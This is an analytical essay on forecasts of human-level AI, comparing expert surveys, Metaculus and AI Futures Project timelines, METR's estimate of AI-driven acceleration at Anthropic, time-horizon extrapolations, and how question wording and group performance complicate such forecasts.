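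We can't yet score most forecasts of human-level AI, because their dates haven't arrived. Sarma and colleagues count this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. But we can look at how the forecasts have changed, and at how accurately forecasters have predicted nearer-term events.

In an early survey, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found that the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts has asked researchers a similar question since 2016, about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, a Hungarian news report, gives the year by which they thought the chance would reach 50%:

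| Survey | Year given | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The wait the researchers predicted shrank by 27 years. If nothing had surprised them, their forecast date would have stayed at 2061 and the wait would have shrunk by only eight years. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT appeared.

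Newer panels also seem to be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presents results from a monthly panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records). The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

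People who follow AI for a living have made the same mistake. In November 2026 METR published a report on Anthropic, based on work at the company from August to October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's earlier figures hadn't shown a sustained doubling. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

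The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed forecasts of AI progress, has been wrong in both directions. When it released its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, its leader Daniel Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely year for an intelligence explosion, though his median forecast was 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. tportal's Croatian news report *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* gives the revised dates as the early 2030s for coding and about 2034 for superintelligence.

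The forecast dates then became earlier again. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030.

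The main reason was METR's report, which attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone made it about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the probability of a figure that high by November was less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and the AI Futures Project deserves credit for publishing the predictions it got wrong. But if a careful forecaster's median estimate can move by three years in three months, we shouldn't rely much on the exact year it gives.

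### Who expects what, and when

The table gives the latest figures for several well-known forecasts. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make predictions. OpenAI's date is a target rather than a forecast, and a company may set an ambitious target to motivate its staff or attract investors.

| Who and when | Exact event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
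| AI Impacts: same survey | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: panel, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Metaculus: about 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
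| Metaculus: about 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | First "general AI system", which must also pass a robotics test | October 2032 |
| OpenAI: target, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues: November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027 |

Only the last forecast takes METR's November report into account. AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024 and predate all the models that now hold the records. Portfolio also reports that only about 10% of the researchers contacted replied, and that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences where AI Impacts found its names.

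The Forecasting Research Institute's dates look earlier than they should, because they assume AGI arrives this century. The panel's median estimate of that was 80%. If the experts gave an even chance of AGI by 2050 on that assumption, their overall chance of AGI by 2050 was only about 40%. (This is rough, because the two medians may come from different people.)

Researchers don't agree about whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks. 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but the disagreement isn't surprising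 because the definition doesn't specify which tasks count.

AI companies tend to give earlier forecasts. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as expecting systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Company leaders have the advantage of knowing about unreleased models, but they also have products to sell.

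Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a range of dates for AGI, which shows the forecaster's uncertainty better than a single year would. It defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and puts the chance of it at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The middle half of this forecast therefore covers 18 years.

### How wording changes the answer

The two AI Impacts dates in the table are 56 years apart, although both come from the same survey. The question about tasks, as worded in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told people to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The other question, as AI Impacts defines it, was when machines *could be built*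 to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

Neither question is about when firms will replace workers, so slow adoption can't explain the gap. The dates are in the wrong order. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation by the time they can do every task.

In 2022 AI Impacts gave each respondent a random subset of the questions. If it did the same in 2024, the gap between the answers about tasks and occupations can't come from one question reaching more optimistic people. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people imagine something like an exam when they read "task", but a surgeon or a plumber when they read "occupation". Either way, many respondents can't simply have reported a firm date they already had in mind.

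Smaller changes in how a question is asked also affect the answers. Some respondents give the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, while others give the chance that it will happen by a particular year. Both questions should produce the same forecast, but Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

Readers can also misunderstand a survey's results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average expert's answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute at first reported this as the probability of the rapid scenario, then corrected it after criticism. The two differ because someone who is certain that progress will be slow might still answer 23% if they expect about a quarter of the panel to disagree.

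### From twelve hours to a working month

Another way to forecast is to extend a trend. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours. The number of doublings needed to get from one to the other is:

$$\log_2\frac{167}{12} \approx 3.8$$

This takes about 11 months at METR's faster rate of 89 days per doubling, and about 24 months at its slower rate of 196 days.

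Recent models provide a rough check on these forecasts. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on METR's updated chart, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Astra came out seven months after Opus 4.6. In that time, the horizon would have grown to about 62 hours at the faster rate and about 25 at the slower one, so a 40-hour week is between the two. According to Faisal, the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Starting from 40 hours in September, it would reach a working month around April 2027 at that rate. But METR has changed its set of tasks, so the old and new figures aren't strictly comparable.

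Even if the trend continues, a machine that completes month-long tasks only half the time would not be a reliable worker. The time horizon is much shorter if we require a higher success rate or use more realistic tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a horizon of 4 hours at 80% success for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, Naam estimates that models reach 80% success on real work only for tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

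| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | At 89 days each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, 50% success, February 2026 | 3.8 | January 2027 | February 2028 |
| 4 hours, 80% success, March 2026 | 5.4 | July 2027 | February 2029 |
| 16 minutes, 80% success on real tasks at OpenAI, October 2026 | 9.3 | January 2029 | October 2031 |

The starting point therefore matters at least as much as the growth rate. The last row may still be too optimistic, because Naam argues that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. But part of the gap comes from the units. METR times generally skilled people, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster, so sixteen minutes of an expert's work could count as more than two hours on METR's scale.

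Some useful work is hard to measure in hours. For its update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model could double its horizon on programming tasks several times without getting much better at either task.

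Forecasters also don't agree on what a given horizon would mean. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear what horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one does. In April Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone moves the forecast date for fully automated coding about six months earlier.

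The calculation also omits deliberate pauses. A company that stopped training for six months might delay the date by about that long, but holding back a finished model would delay its public release without making it less capable.

Extrapolating from other tasks gives a less dramatic picture. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of AI's performance on text-based tasks from a wide range of jobs. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If current trends persist, they expect the best models to reach success rates of 88–97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. Extending the 2024 and 2025 rates as a straight line in log-odds gives about 93% for the middle of 2030. Success here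 means work of "minimally sufficient" quality, so these forecasts don't show how often AI will do excellent work.

### Which uncertainties more data could reduce

Some of the uncertainty is about definitions. Testing can't settle whether a system must be able to do plumbing to count as AGI. Forecasters can address this by naming an exact event and a way to judge whether it has happened, but people who care about different events will still give different dates.

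More data would help most with measurement. METR has just made its tasks longer and more open-ended, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Much of the best evidence already exists but isn't public. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also depended on Anthropic for access. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the twofold estimate.

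More months of data would also make estimates of the trend more precise, but only for the period they cover. Small differences in growth rate compound quickly. After one year, a horizon that doubles every 89 days is almost five times as long as one that doubles every 196 days, and after three years it is about 100 times as long. This is why Genewein and colleagues warn that a median forecast may be of little use for decisions when growth is exponential or faster.

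The feedback from AI to AI research is harder to estimate, because nobody has seen what happens when machines do nearly all of the research. METR found no evidence of major obstacles over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that it had little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times. Sources also disagree about what caused the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause it, while Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. Publishing the redacted data could help to settle that dispute, but it wouldn't show how strong the feedback would be if machines did nearly all of the research.

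The five methods that Lifland and colleagues call simple models give dates from 2027 to mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several use Anthropic's figures or METR's analysis of Anthropic, and an error there would affect several of the dates at once. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, accepts much of the same evidence and still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

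Policy is uncertain because people haven't decided what to do yet. Zvi reported in *AI #197* in December 2026 that Amodei had published a second essay in favour of slowing frontier AI development. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause. If warnings from Amodei and the project persuade companies or governments to slow down, a forecast of 2027 could turn out wrong partly because people believed it. Better data on the machines can't remove this uncertainty. Making separate forecasts with and without a pause helps, and Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions of this kind.

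### Forecasting groups instead of machines

All of these forecasts are about what machines will be able to do, but Malone's third premise is about groups. No known survey or forecasting site includes forecasts of when groups of people and computers will reach a particular level of performance.

The closest forecast on group capability is probably from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which in spring 2026 also considered how AI would affect people's ability to solve problems and make difficult decisions over the next 20 years. That question is about individuals rather than teams, and a person could become worse at solving problems alone while their team, including the AI, became better. Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as more capable than large human organisations, but this comparison doesn't cover what the two could do together.

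We can't forecast how capable groups will become by adding a few years to a forecast for machines. Capable machines may go unused for a long time. Astral Codex Ten gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. Groups with the same machine can also get very different results. In the Gap experiment, pairs who had to follow a set procedure with Copilot did much worse than pairs who used it however they liked, a difference that even a perfect forecast of Copilot's abilities wouldn't have predicted.

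A forecast's implications for groups also depend on the standard they are compared with. If a forecast of a much better model proves accurate, augmentation could become more likely but synergy less likely, because the model alone would also be harder to beat.

A useful forecast would have to specify the people, the tasks, the machine and the standard. For example, forecasters could predict whether, by the end of 2028, a preregistered experiment will find that randomly assigned teams of three people with a leading AI model score at least 0.2 standard deviations higher than the same model alone, averaged over ten kinds of task. Researchers could repeat the experiment every year with the newest model, so forecasters would learn how accurate they were long before 2042.
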